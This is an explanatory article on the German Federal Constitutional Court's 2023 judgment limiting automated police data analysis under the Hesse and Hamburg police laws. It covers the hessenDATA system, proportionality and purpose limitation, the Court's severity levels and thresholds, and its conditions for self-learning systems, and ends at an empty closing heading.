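# The German Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling on automated police data analysis

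## The police software, the two laws and the rights at stake

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of two state laws that let police use automated data analysis to prevent crime. In such analysis, software searches stored police data for links, patterns or new leads. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. It did not forbid automated analysis, but held that the more deeply a law lets police intrude, the stronger the grounds it must require before they may use it.

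Policing in Germany is mainly the responsibility of the sixteen states, each with its own police law. Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, was the first to write a power of automated data analysis into state law, and Hamburg copied it with small changes. *Automated data analysis* (2023), the abridged English version of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, reports that police in Hesse used the power thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its own.

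### hessenDATA

Hesse's police began looking for analysis software in 2016, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels and in the same year as attacks in Germany, in Würzburg, Ansbach and at a Berlin Christmas market. A parliamentary inquiry later examined the purchase, and much of what outsiders know about the system comes from its interim report, the Hessischer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3* (2019). Andreas Röhrig, who had worked on the state's security strategy, told the inquiry that officers could need weeks or months to go through the phones and computers from a single investigation.

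The interior minister, Peter Beuth, had seen a possible remedy in May 2016, when he and members of the state parliament visited the American software company Palantir in Palo Alto. On 31 May 2017 the police technology directorate awarded Palantir a contract of up to twelve months for its Gotham program without a full tender, citing special urgency. A long-term contract, initially for five years, followed on 14 December. The inquiry found no breach of procurement law, though members from three opposition parties attached dissenting reports.

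Hesse ran Gotham under the name hessenDATA. The software came without data of its own, so Hesse connected it to three police databases. POLAS, the police information system, holds law enforcement records. CRIME-ST stores data that police keep for future investigations. ComVor, the case management system, matters most for the later argument because it covers everything the police handle, and so includes data on complainants, witnesses and people in traffic accidents as well as suspects.

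Police also loaded telephone traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Some of it came from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a particular mast during a particular period. Most of those phones belong to people not involved in any crime. Police also loaded telexes, a kind of internal e-mail between police stations, and the contents of seized mobile phones.

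An officer named David Frank showed the inquiry how this changed police work. After the Berlin attack, the federal police circulated about twenty telephone numbers and a few Facebook identifiers belonging to the attacker, Anis Amri, and asked every station to check them. Officers used to enter each number into each database by hand. In hessenDATA, they could mark the word "Amri" in the circular, and the program linked the circular to his record. A later search by his full name or date of birth would then bring up the circular, even though it identified him only by surname.

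The system could read the source databases but not alter them, and it had no direct connection to the internet. It did not draw automatically on the databases of other states, the federal government or foreign countries, although police could request such data and add them where the law allowed. In individual cases, they could also add material from tapped phones or bugged homes and, with a prior court order, data from social networks. They used no data from the domestic intelligence services, according to the interior minister.

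At the hearing on 20 December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry told the Court that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA. Most were criminal investigators, all had special training, and their unit determined which data they could see. They used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, roughly 2,000 to avert a danger and the other 12,000 as a precaution against serious crime. The Court reviewed only the power the police relied on in those 12,000 cases.

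It is harder to say how much the software achieved. The police credited it with the arrest of a 17-year-old from Eschwege who, they said, was about to commit an attack, and one officer told the inquiry that they could not have prevented the attack otherwise. Beuth cited the same case in his reply to a parliamentary question from Torsten Felstehausen, in *Nutzung hessenDATA durch Behörden und Dienststellen außerhalb der hessischen Polizei* (2022). According to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), an official from Hesse told the hearing about the arrest of a suspected cash machine bomber, whose car the software had placed near several crime scenes. These accounts of single cases come from the authorities that bought and ran the system. They make its usefulness plausible but give no success rate and no count of the people it wrongly brought to police attention.

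### The two provisions

For its first year, hessenDATA had no specific statute governing it. The state's data protection office objected early. Its witness before the inquiry, Ms Dembowski, said that the software processed nearly all the data the police held, alongside everyday police work, and that her office therefore thought it needed a special legal basis. The state parliament created one in § 25a of Hesse's police act, in force from 4 July 2018. This settled the objection for a time, but the Hessian data protection commissioner later told the Court that § 25a was itself unconstitutional.

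The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), the full German judgment, reproduces both provisions. Under § 25a police could, "in justified individual cases", run stored personal data through an automated application on either of two grounds:

- The first alternative allowed analysis as a precaution to prevent any offence listed in § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the catalogue of serious crimes for which investigators may tap telephones. Police did not have to show a danger that was already identifiable, in the sense of specific facts pointing to a foreseeable kind of incident and to particular people.
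- The second alternative allowed analysis to avert a danger to the existence or security of the federation or a state, to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to property of significant value that the public has an interest in preserving. Hesse added environmental damage of equal weight.

A further subsection said police could use the analysis to establish connections between people, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and matters, filter out insignificant information, match incoming information to known facts and evaluate the data statistically. It named no databases or techniques. The head of the police authority, or an official appointed by the head, had to order the introduction of such a system and any major change to it, after consulting the data protection commissioner. By June 2019 Hesse had issued five of these orders, each for a general field of crime rather than a particular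 case. It issued no more, and hessenDATA was still operating under those five orders when the case came before the Court.

The drafters of the Hessian bill justified the power by arguing that signs of coming crimes could go unnoticed because police data lay in many separate systems, each with its own purposes, users and types of record, and nobody saw the pieces together. Their main example was the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people and carried out bombings and robberies between 1998 and 2011 without the authorities detecting it. The drafters cited problems in the flow of information during the murders. Maximilian Pichl, who studied the parliamentary inquiries into the group, describes the security authorities as unable or unwilling to help end the killings. Linking databases can help when the authorities are unable to act because nobody has connected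 facts already on file, but it does little about unwillingness, so the NSU case only partly supports the drafters' argument.

Hamburg's law, § 49 of its police data processing act, took effect on 24 December 2019. It referred to data in "police filing systems", while Hesse's law referred to stored data, and it left out environmental damage. After an expert hearing, Hamburg's parliament also replaced the word *Datenanalyse* (data analysis) with *Datenauswertung* (data interpretation) to make clear that it did not want software, possibly self-learning, that evaluates content on its own. The senator for the interior said the city planned no predictive policing and wanted a broader search tool for individual cases, to do what a detective or case officer had once done by hand. The Court saw no significant difference between the two words, so "automated data analysis" covers both laws.

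Hamburg had not tried to build a platform like Hesse's, but North Rhine-Westphalia already used a system on the same technical basis, and Bavaria was developing one. Bavaria's framework contract with Palantir let other states order the product without running their own tenders. A ruling on the Hesse and Hamburg laws was therefore bound to matter well beyond those two states.

### The complainants and the rights they invoked

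Five people filed a complaint against the Hessian law on 2 July 2019, and six filed one against the Hamburg law on 20 November 2020. The Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, GFF), which litigates on fundamental rights, organised both complaints with other civil liberties groups. The complainants in Hesse included the defence lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız and the retired teacher Silvia Gingold. The domestic intelligence service has watched Gingold since her youth, according to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* names the defence lawyer Britta Eder and the journalists Sebastian Friedrich and Katharina Schipkowski among the Hamburg complainants.

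Friedrich researches the extreme right and sometimes attends its events undercover. He feared that an automated analysis would place him among the people he investigates, he said in an interview carried in site36's *German Constitutional Court hears case on automated data analysis by the police*. The GFF called such people "by-catch" and argued that a shared address or football club could be enough for the software to link two people. One of its lawyers, Lea Beckmann, added that the program might concentrate on groups the police were already watching and reinforce existing prejudice.

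The complainants relied above all on the right to informational self-determination. They also invoked the inviolability of the home and the privacy of telecommunications where police fed in material from bugged homes or tapped telephones. The Hessian group added the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, for data that police had obtained by secretly searching computers remotely. Both groups complained that people had too little chance to learn of an analysis and challenge it in court.

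The Court admitted the complaints only against the threshold for interference in the first alternative, meaning the factual grounds police must have before they may use the power. It did not rule on the other points because the complainants had not sufficiently shown a possible violation, and the second alternative stayed in force.

### Informational self-determination and proportionality

The right to informational self-determination entitles people to decide for themselves whether and how their personal data is disclosed and used. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not name this right. The Court derived it in its 1983 census judgment from the articles on the free development of personality (Article 2(1)) and human dignity (Article 1(1)).

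A state act that restricts a fundamental right is called an interference, and it is lawful only if a statute authorizes it and it is sufficiently justified. The Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose personal data the software uses, whether the person is a suspect or a witness to a traffic accident. It interferes both because police use the data beyond the occasion for which they collected them and because the software may produce knowledge about a person that no single file contained.

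An interference with a right becomes a violation if the state cannot justify it under the proportionality test, which has four steps. The law must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it can further that aim, and necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would work equally well. Finally, it must be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that the burden on the right is reasonable in relation to what the state hopes to gain.

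Both provisions passed the first three steps, which the Court covered briefly, so the outcome depended on the fourth. Preventing serious crime more effectively is a legitimate aim. Hesse's government had explained that police face growing and increasingly varied data, especially on terrorism and organised crime, and that conventional searches are too slow to find what matters. On this basis, the Court accepted that automated analysis could help and that no less intrusive method would yield the same knowledge as effectively. It did not ask for a count of prevented attacks, which German constitutional law does not require at the suitability step.

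### Purpose limitation

To weigh the burden at that step, the Court began with how police had obtained the data. It could use an established rule, purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data according to the purpose for which the state collected them. The Court had worked out this rule in detail in a 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office.

The authority that collected the data can reuse them fairly easily within the original purpose, meaning for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. It may treat the data merely as a lead, without showing a new danger or suspicion. For example, police who tapped a telephone to stop a bombing could go back to the recordings for clues to another planned attack.

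Reusing data for a new purpose requires a separate legal basis. For data from intrusive surveillance, the Court applies a test known as hypothetical recollection. Under this test, the new use is allowed only if the constitution would let the state collect the same data again, by comparably intrusive means, for that purpose. In the example, the police could not use the recordings to investigate a series of bicycle thefts, because bicycle theft could not justify tapping a telephone.

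The comparison concerns the seriousness of the crime or the importance of the threatened interest. The factual grounds can be weaker than those for the original collection, because the data normally need only offer a specific starting point for further investigation. But every new use of recordings from bugged homes or data from remote computer searches requires an acute or at least identifiable danger, as the original measure did.

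All this depends on police knowing where each piece of data came from. Neither provision distinguished data by source or original purpose, and the Court observed that compliance would in practice require labeling the data. Using data that another authority had collected and passed on would always count as reuse for a new purpose. The judges pressed the point at the hearing, where, according to the GFF, it emerged that the data's origin was not marked at all. The Court left open whether Hesse and Hamburg complied, because the complainants had not raised the issue in an admissible form.

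Full compliance with purpose limitation would not have made the two provisions constitutional. That principle dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, and their working hours limited how much they could find out. The Federal Constitutional Court called it legitimate to remove that limit with software, but doing so lets police assemble profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search would have produced. The analysis therefore adds to the burden imposed by the original data collection, and the judges had to assess that additional burden.

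## How the Court graded intrusions and matched thresholds to them

How much the software adds to the burden depends on what a law lets police do with it. In paragraphs 66 to 122 of the judgment, the Court set out a general scheme for grading that burden and deciding what grounds police must have at each grade. It then applied the scheme to the Hesse and Hamburg laws.

### Why analysis needs its own justification

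Police have always linked data from different sources, as when a detective compares a witness statement with an old burglary file, and the Federal Constitutional Court saw nothing unusual in that. Software can go further by linking a person to an address, the address to a car and the car to a second person, creating an entirely new suspicion. It can also fill gaps in what police know about someone with assumptions calculated from the people around them, or draw on mere correlations. The result can come close to a full profile of a person, so purpose limitation may not be enough by itself.

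The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) had already ruled on a similar power in a case about the counter-terrorism database, which police and intelligence services share. It held that extended use of the data to avert dangers requires at least an identifiable danger. In 2023 the Court applied this reasoning to ordinary police records, which cover far more people.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, consider it settled since the ruling that automated analysis is a considerable interference in its own right. "Considerable" fits wide powers better than narrow ones, because the Court regarded the added burden as minor if a law allows only a simple comparison of a manageable amount of data from narrowly defined sources.

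Some lawyers would start the review before anyone runs a search. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that police already interfere seriously with the right when they merge their databases into a permanent pool. Because the pool holds data on victims, witnesses and bystanders, Botta thinks the law must specify whose data may be kept there and for how long. The Court accepted that joining separate data affects the right. But apart from telephone traffic data, it treated the pool's contents mainly as one factor in the severity of the analysis and set no separate conditions for them.

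### What makes an interference more severe

The Court began with the questions it asks of any measure that affects informational self-determination: how many people the measure affects, whether they gave the police any cause, how private the information is and what disadvantages they have reason to fear. Secrecy makes an intrusion more serious, and people rarely notice that software has analysed their data. The Court treats an intrusion as especially serious if it produces a profile of a person's movements, habits or way of life over a longer period, or if it makes police more likely to investigate people who have no connection to any wrongdoing.

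A legislature can influence how severe an intrusion is through the data and methods it allows. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities (DSK) read the ruling the same way in their joint resolution *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023).

The less a statute limits the amount and type of data, the more serious the interference. The Court listed many possible limits, several of which concern the data's source. A statute can admit only data that the police force collected itself, or only data from authorities in the same state or at least in Germany. It can exclude material from social networks or the intelligence services. It can also restrict the analysis to data from one field of police work, such as counter-terrorism, or to data needed to prevent a short list of crimes.

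The risk to bystanders strongly affects how severe an interference is. The interference is milder if the software uses only data on people linked by facts to sufficiently serious crimes, and on their contacts, because others are then less likely to become targets by accident. The number of bystanders in the data is not decisive, however. The Court considered the interference less severe if the comparison takes only seconds and people who produce no match face no further police action.

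Retention periods limit how much data can build up. For most data, the Court treated them as one factor among many, but it set a firm condition for telephone traffic data, including the results of radio cell queries. If police can keep large amounts of such data in the pool, the law must substantially limit the quantity and set a maximum storage period. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) gives legislatures a firmer guide to retention than the 2023 judgment did, because it sets conditions for storing data as a precaution against possible future crimes. Police need a prognosis, based on sufficient facts, that the stored data can help to prevent or prosecute such crimes, and the law must set an appropriate retention period. The prognosis normally weakens with time unless something new happens.

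Excluding biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial measurements, also reduces severity, and so can limits on photographs, video and audio. The interference is less severe if officers must add files by hand for each analysis instead of the system adding them automatically. An internet connection makes it more severe because it gives access to very large amounts of data. The Court also considered the number of users, because if only a few trained officers have access, they will probably run fewer analyses and process less data.

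The methods form a similar scale. Simple matching is at the mild end. An officer enters a person's details and the system shows where they occur. More steps and more links between databases make the process more complex, but the law can limit how many steps the software may take before a person has to intervene.

Open searches are among the most severe intrusions. Police let the software look for statistical anomalies and link them automatically to other data, without starting from a search term connected to a known case. This can lead police to information they previously had no reason to seek. The software itself produces the first signs of a danger, and these may concern people who did nothing to attract attention. The Court therefore held that the less a statute demands as a reason for the analysis, the more precisely it must regulate the search method. It also held that police may never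 search large stocks of personal data for unknown patterns if neither a specific reason in the individual case nor rules on the method limit the search.

The seriousness of the interference also depends on the kind of result the system produces. A system that identifies dangerous or endangered places usually interferes less than one that produces findings about people. Interference is particularly serious if the software evaluates the facts itself instead of only showing matches, above all if it rates how dangerous a person is, which the Court called "predictive policing". A statute can make the interference less serious by restricting what police may do with the new information.

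The risk of error and discrimination also makes an intrusion more serious. The Court accepted that automation might prevent some discrimination but saw a risk that it would amplify discrimination. Automation becomes harder to justify the closer its effects come to the unequal treatment that Article 3(3) of the Basic Law forbids, for instance on grounds of origin or religion. A statute that allows police to search large amounts of data for statistical connections must ensure adequate data quality and guard against biased selection. The difficulty of tracing how the software reached a result also matters, because people cannot challenge errors, and supervisors cannot correct them, unless someone can find them.

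Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, arranges these factors as scales, from limited to broad data, from manual to automatic selection, and from simple search to machine learning. He calls the resulting test complex and ambiguous but grants that it gives legislatures some barriers and guidance. The criticism is fair for laws that fall between the extremes, because the Court described both ends of each scale without assigning weights to the factors. Nobody can therefore calculate how far narrowing the data makes up for using a more advanced method.

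### The three levels

Once a court has judged how severe an interference a statute allows, it can assess whether the statute's requirements are strict enough to justify that interference. This depends on the legal interest the police want to protect and on the threshold for interference.

| Severity of the interference the statute allows | Legal interest | Threshold for interference |
|---|---|---|
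| Serious | Particularly weighty | At least an identifiable danger |
| Less serious | At least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious | Particularly weighty | May be lower than an identifiable danger |
| No deeper insight than officers could realistically gain by hand, or findings about places only | As purpose limitation requires | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

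Serious intrusions must meet the same conditions as most secret surveillance that reaches deep into private life. The analysis must protect a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty, or the existence or security of the federation or a state. Property can qualify only if it is read narrowly to cover things such as infrastructure vital to society. A legislature may refer to crimes that threaten these interests instead of naming the interests themselves.

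The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) had developed the test of identifiable danger in its judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office. Police must have factual indications that a specific danger to a protected interest may be emerging, and general experience alone is not enough. Specific facts must support the prediction, in the individual case, that events will lead to harm for which someone is responsible. Police do not yet have to be able to predict with sufficient probability how the harm will come about. But the facts must allow them to conclude:

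- what kind of incident threatens, at least in outline, and that it will happen within a foreseeable time; and
- that particular people will be involved, about whom police know enough to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them.

For terrorism, the Court also allows police to act if a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that he or she will commit a terrorist offence in the not too distant future, even if police cannot yet tell what form the offence will take.

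Less serious interferences need only one of the two strict elements. Police may act on an identifiable danger to an interest of merely considerable weight, for example to prevent crimes of considerable importance. They may also act before a danger is identifiable if they are protecting a particularly weighty interest, though the Court did not define how much earlier.

At the lowest level, the software saves police time but gives them no deeper insight into anyone's life than they could realistically have gained without it. Purpose limitation may then be sufficient, as it may be for a tool that only identifies dangerous or endangered places without producing personal information. Even here, police need a reason to analyse personal data. Purpose limitation meets this requirement because it ties each reuse to a task and to an interest worth protecting.

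### An invented example: arson under three statutes

Suppose someone has set fire to four occupied houses in one town within eight weeks, and police want to prevent a fifth fire. The Court has not ruled on any of the three statutes that follow. Because the fires threaten lives, the interest at stake is particularly weighty in all three examples, and only the threshold varies. Criminal procedure law would govern an investigation of the earlier fires aimed at convicting the arsonist.

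Statute (a) allows officers to enter a suspect's name and see which of their own records contain it. A neighbour has reported seeing a man near two of the fires. Officers could find the same records by searching each database in turn, so purpose limitation may be enough. They must still observe the limits on reusing each record, and they need a reason to look the man up, which the neighbour's report gives them, but they do not have to show that he is about to start another fire.

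Statute (b) allows fixed searches of data on people whom facts connect to serious crimes and on their close contacts. Officers have no suspect, but a witness saw a white van at the second fire. They search for people with a record of arson who live near the fires and have access to such a van, directly or through a contact. The software runs a set number of steps and displays the matches without evaluating them. Officers could hardly make these connections by hand, but because the statute limits the people, the steps and the results, a court would probably call the interference less serious. Because lives are at stake, the statute could then let police search before a danger is identifiable, perhaps as soon as facts suggest that the four fires form a series. If it allowed the same searches to protect empty parked cars, it would have to require an identifiable danger.

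Statute (c) allows open searches of all police records, including those of witnesses and people in traffic accidents, and lets the software rate how dangerous each person is. This is a serious interference, so police need an identifiable danger. They can predict another house fire within weeks, which meets the requirements of kind and time. But if they have no idea who is behind the fires, they cannot aim the analysis at particular people and may not begin it. The strict threshold therefore rules out a search of everyone when police might most want one. Police do not need a full name, however, and may know enough to act if the facts point to a small group they can tell apart from everyone else.

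The Court grades a statute by what it allows, even if police use only part of it. Officers who used statute (c) just to look up the neighbour's suspect would still need an identifiable danger, unless another provision allowed the simple lookup. A legislature that wants quick routine searches therefore has good reason to authorise them in a separate, narrow provision.

### Who must write the limits

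Limits on data and methods lower the threshold only if they have a sufficient legal basis. German constitutional law requires parliament itself to set the essential terms of an interference in clear language. Police cannot lower the threshold by using the software cautiously or configuring it to do less than the law permits.

If parliament wants police to use the analysis before a danger is identifiable, it must settle the basic rules itself. In particular, the statute must:

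- specify which databases police may include and how far the system may draw on them automatically;
- limit access to particular, suitably qualified officers, unless the usable data are very narrow from the outset;
- exclude data from bugged homes and remote computer searches, and restrict data from other serious interferences to cases in which they offer a specific starting point for averting danger to a comparably weighty interest; and
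- set basic limits on the method and the degree of automation.

Police must label or separate the sensitive data before an analysis, because sorting them out afterwards would be too late. The Court held that police may not use the power to prevent crimes at this early stage until the safeguards work in practice. A legislature can also lower the severity of the intrusion by requiring search terms based on the facts of a case or by forbidding danger ratings, but the statute must at least outline those limits too.

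Parliament may leave organisational and technical details to the administration, since these rules are highly specialised and need frequent updating. It can authorise ordinances, which are binding rules made by the executive, or oblige authorities to write more detailed administrative rules. For example, if the statute does not list every database, it must ensure that published lower-ranking rules do. The administration must lay down its rules in general form, document them and publish them.

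Courts normally clarify the law gradually, by deciding cases in which people challenge what an authority has done. This largely fails with automated data analysis, because someone who never learns that software has analysed their data cannot go to court. The Court wanted published rules to make up for this, above all by giving data protection officers a standard against which to check the police.

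Some safeguards are necessary at every level of severity. Police must write down, in their own words for each case, why they are analysing particular databases to prevent particular crimes. Independent data protection officers and the police's own data protection officers can share supervision and rely on random checks. Complex software also requires precautions against the errors specific to it, and possibly a law that makes the state monitor how it develops. The Court did not spell out these requirements further because they were not at issue in the case.

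The Court also left open the larger question of whether a strict threshold is enough by itself. Even if a statute allowed the analysis only for identifiable dangers to particularly weighty interests, parliament might still have to limit the data and methods.

### Conditions for self-learning systems

The Court used the term self-learning systems for AI that refines police search profiles or creates its own. Officers ordinarily supply these profiles, based on criminological experience. A self-learning system can also use its results in further stages of analysis. It may move so far from its original programming that nobody can retrace how it reached a result, and the state could lose control over it. The Court also pointed to the risk of discriminatory algorithms. If the software comes from a private company or another state, outsiders might manipulate it or gain access to the data unnoticed.

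The Court held that a statute allowing police to run an analysis before a danger is identifiable must expressly exclude self-learning systems, even if the police do not currently use one. If the statute requires an identifiable danger, AI remains possible, but only with special procedural safeguards. These must provide sufficient protection even though the results are harder for people to retrace. The Court did not say what the safeguards should be.

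bidt's *artificial intelligence in court*, from a Bavarian research institute, describes the Court's standards as resting on the premise that police would use AI. Hesse used only an algorithm, but the wording of its law would have allowed AI as well. The description goes too far for a scheme that also covers simple name searches, though it explains why the Court dealt with AI in a case about a system that did not use it.

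It is less clear what counts as self-learning. The Court contrasted self-learning systems with deterministic ones, whose functions programmers fix in advance and which cannot change on their own. Deterministic systems can also be hard to understand, and a law that permits complex ones must contain protective rules. A model that learned its patterns from data before delivery but does not change in use fits neither category neatly. The Court was concerned about patterns that no officer supplied, which suggests that the stricter rules should apply to such a model, but it did not address the point. In September 2026, *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026) still described the constitutional limits on AI in police data analysis as open in many respects.

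## The governments' defence and why the two provisions failed

Under the Court's scheme, the two laws could keep their low threshold only if they allowed much less than their broad wording suggested. Both governments argued that the laws were this limited, in written statements that the Court summarises in the full German judgment. Hesse's state chancellery described the analysis as a faster way to combine and display data that police already held lawfully, and denied that it produced personality profiles. Hamburg's justice ministry called the interference moderate at most, arguing that an automated search was no different from an officer looking something up in a file.

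The Court disagreed and placed both laws at the most serious level of interference, which requires an identifiable danger. The first alternative in each law did not include that requirement.

### Existing rules on police data

Hesse argued that the analysis needed no special rules because § 25a had to be read together with the rest of its law. General police and data protection law already imposed purpose limitation and required the police to log their searches and delete old data. An internal scheme of roles and rights determined which officers could see which data. Hesse also argued that the people in the databases were not a random part of the population, because police had recorded each of them for a lawful reason.

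The Court accepted that general rules could limit the data and so reduce the severity of the interference, but it was unclear whether they applied. Hamburg's own lawyer said at the hearing that one could read § 49 as exempting the analysis from purpose limitation altogether. The Court found this reading reasonable, since it is hard to respect the purpose for which each item was collected in a pool designed to merge them. In Hesse, the police act left unclear whether the general rules applied to case management data. The Hessian and federal data protection commissioners had assumed in writing that the act exempted these data, but at the hearing the interior ministry and the Hessian commissioner said that it did not.

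This mattered because hessenDATA automatically took in case management data, which greatly increased the volume of data analysed. If the general rules applied, police could reuse an item for a new purpose only if it offered a specific starting point for an investigation. The Court asked how police could ensure this for every item. The ministry replied that, from a criminological point of view, one could never rule out that an item might help prevent the crime in question. It added that the police knew no "uninvolved" people, because being documented in the system made a person involved.

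A relevance test excludes nothing if every item might be relevant. The reply also weakened the chancellery's point that police had recorded everyone for a reason. Police have good reason to write down the name of a witness to a traffic accident, but the accident gives them no grounds to include that witness in a search for future criminals.

Both states required police to label data by origin but allowed broad exemptions, and police were not labelling the data. In Hesse's case management system, labelling was not even possible. The ministry said that police used data from especially serious interferences only under the second alternative, to avert a danger. The Federal Constitutional Court could not see how the police kept such data out of the other analyses. Nobody filtered new entries before they went into the platform. They were transferred automatically so that officers could find information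 too recent to have reached other systems. Labels alone would not have solved the problem, because the system also needed technical and organisational safeguards to enforce the limits.

The federal commissioner told the hearing that a single radio cell query delivers about 100,000 pieces of data, and the Hessian commissioner said that results from the previous two years were available. According to the ministry, police did not use telephone traffic data for the first alternative. The Court accepted that this seemed to limit the amount of data in practice, but held that a clear and transparent rule had to guarantee this limit, especially without labels on the data.

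The Court took the same view of the scheme of roles and rights. Such a scheme could help enforce purpose limitation, but § 25a did not require one, and Hesse had not published its own as a general rule.

Hamburg had at least confined its power to "police filing systems", but its law defined a filing system as any structured collection of personal data, regardless of who first collected the data. The term could therefore cover data from other German states, foreign countries or private bodies. Police could also create new filing systems at short notice.

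### Restraint in practice

Both governments also said that police did not intend to use their powers in full and, with the technology of the time, could not have done so. Hamburg had not built a platform, and police in Hesse did not use the more far-reaching methods that § 25a allowed. Hamburg added that a legislature may keep a law open to new technology.

None of this changed the constitutional requirements, because the Court assesses a law by what it permits, including the use of technology that does not yet exist. If a provision would allow a more powerful function once someone develops it, the law must meet the requirements for that function from the start. The Court therefore examined the provisions' wording rather than what the software could do in 2022. The wording allowed police to process unlimited data by methods the law did not limit and to create "comprehensive profiles of persons,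 groups and circles with a single click".

Without this rule, people's protection would depend on decisions that the police could reverse without asking parliament or telling the public. The rule may still seem harsh on a police force that has behaved with restraint. It also allows laws that are open to new technology, provided the legislature accepts the stricter threshold that goes with them.

### Hamburg's choice of words

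Hamburg also asked the Court to interpret its law in line with its parliament's intention. The parliament had seen the problem and tried to solve it by writing "data interpretation" into the law. During the legislative process, the senator for the interior had compared the planned tool to a more advanced form of data matching and distinguished it from *Rasterfahndung*, in which police screen large datasets for people who fit a profile.

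The Court acknowledged the attempt but found too little evidence of it in the text. Hamburg's law already had a separate provision for simple matching, which suggested that § 49 allowed something more. § 49(2) also still listed aims, such as finding connections between people and evaluating data statistically, that the Court thought would require data mining. The law did not make clear that the software could only display matches for particular search criteria and could not replace an officer's assessment.

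The Court did follow the legislature's intention on another point, to Hamburg's disadvantage. A general provision of the same law, § 11, allowed police to process a person's data to prevent crime only if facts suggested that this person would commit offences. The Court considered whether this could also serve as a minimum requirement for data analysis under § 49. But Hamburg's legislature regarded § 49 as a special rule exempt from that requirement, and the city confirmed this at the hearing. The Court therefore declined to read into § 49 a limit that the legislature had deliberately left out.

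### "Justified individual cases"

The governments' most substantial argument rested on the words "in justified individual cases". Hamburg said these words always required factual indications of a coming offence. Hesse argued that the more valuable the threatened interest, the less certain the forecast had to be, so an initial suspicion would normally be enough. The Court's scheme allows such a trade-off only for less serious interferences.

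At the hearing, Hesse described a narrower practice. Police first needed facts supporting a suspicion that someone had already committed an offence from the catalogue in § 100a(2), and then had to expect similar offences in future. This approach suits crimes that people usually commit in series. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that this practice narrowed the power and that the analysis could remain preventive, because the suspicion was only the basis for a forecast. A case-by-case test would also stop police from searching the data without a lead.

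Other statements made the limit look weaker. Police examined the circumstances of each suspected offence, but they had also identified whole fields of crime in which they always expected further offences. They treated all the data in the platform as suitable because such data were generally useful, without checking further whether the data could help in the particular case. The interior minister had earlier told the state parliament that an "individual case" could be a procedure or project linked to an investigation. The Hessian commissioner reported that police used hessenDATA in projects that went beyond individual investigations. Hesse had not published its practice, so the Court could not examine it more closely.

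Even in its strictest form, the practice did not require an identifiable danger. In the hypothetical arson case, four fires could satisfy Hesse's test if the circumstances suggested a fifth, but an identifiable danger would also require facts pointing to particular people. § 25a itself contained no part of the two-part test. The word "justified" added no clear limit, and according to the ministry it did not even oblige officers to give written reasons.

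The governments were right that the Court had accepted an "individual case" requirement in other security laws. But in those laws, the requirement supplemented a threshold the law already defined, or it applied to less intrusive measures. The law on the counter-terrorism database also refers to the individual case, but it requires facts suggesting that someone will commit a serious terrorist offence and, on the Court's reading, an identifiable danger.

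Under the ruling, Hesse's two-part test could still be a starting point for a future law if the legislature narrowed the data and methods enough to justify a lower threshold and set out the test in detail in the law itself. The Court did not decide what such a law would have to look like.

### Preparatory offences and future prosecutions

The catalogue of crimes caused a separate problem, because it includes offences that consist of mere preparation. One is preparing a serious act of violence against the state, an offence a person can commit by taking lessons in making explosives for such an attack. Under the two laws, police could run an analysis to prevent the lessons, when an attack might still be a remote possibility.

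Preparation can create a danger to life, but it does not always do so. The Court therefore allows a legislature to refer to preparatory offences only if the law also requires, in each case, a specific or identifiable danger to the interest that the offence protects, and neither law included this requirement.

Both states also defined crime prevention to include preparing to prosecute future offences, so police could analyse data to gain knowledge for later investigations, again without any identifiable danger. Hamburg argued that the words "justified individual cases" excluded this use. The Court replied that the law's definition clearly included it and that only an express exception could remove it.

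### The orders

The Court normally declares an unconstitutional provision void, as it did with Hamburg's first alternative. It declared Hesse's first alternative incompatible with the Basic Law but let police keep using it until a new law took effect, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023), the notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), records that both orders have the force of law.

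During the transition, police in Hesse could run an analysis under the first alternative only if:

- sufficiently specific facts supported a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious offence listed in § 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the narrower catalogue for secret computer searches;
- the circumstances of that suspicion led them to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb, or the existence or security of the federation or a state;
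- they explained in writing, for each case, why these conditions were met and why the data they used were specifically suited to preventing the expected offence; and
- they ensured that the analysis included no data from bugged homes, remote computer searches, telephone tapping, traffic data requests, long-term observation, undercover officers, informants or similarly serious interferences.

These conditions turned Hesse's own practice into a stricter, binding rule. They still did not require an identifiable danger, restrict the methods or exclude case management data as a whole. They should not be treated as a model for a permanent law, and the Court said they did not predetermine the new provisions.

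The Court temporarily preserved Hesse's provision but not Hamburg's, because only Hesse was using its power. The Court can leave an unconstitutional law in force for a time if striking it down immediately would remove the legal basis for protecting exceptionally important public interests, and if the continued interference with people's rights is tolerable in the meantime. Hesse's police regularly relied on the first alternative to prevent serious crime and had not used its most far-reaching possibilities. This restraint could not make the law constitutional, but it helped to justify the transition period. Hamburg had not shown that it planned to use its power in the short or medium term, so the Court saw no reason to preserve it.

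### What the Court left undecided

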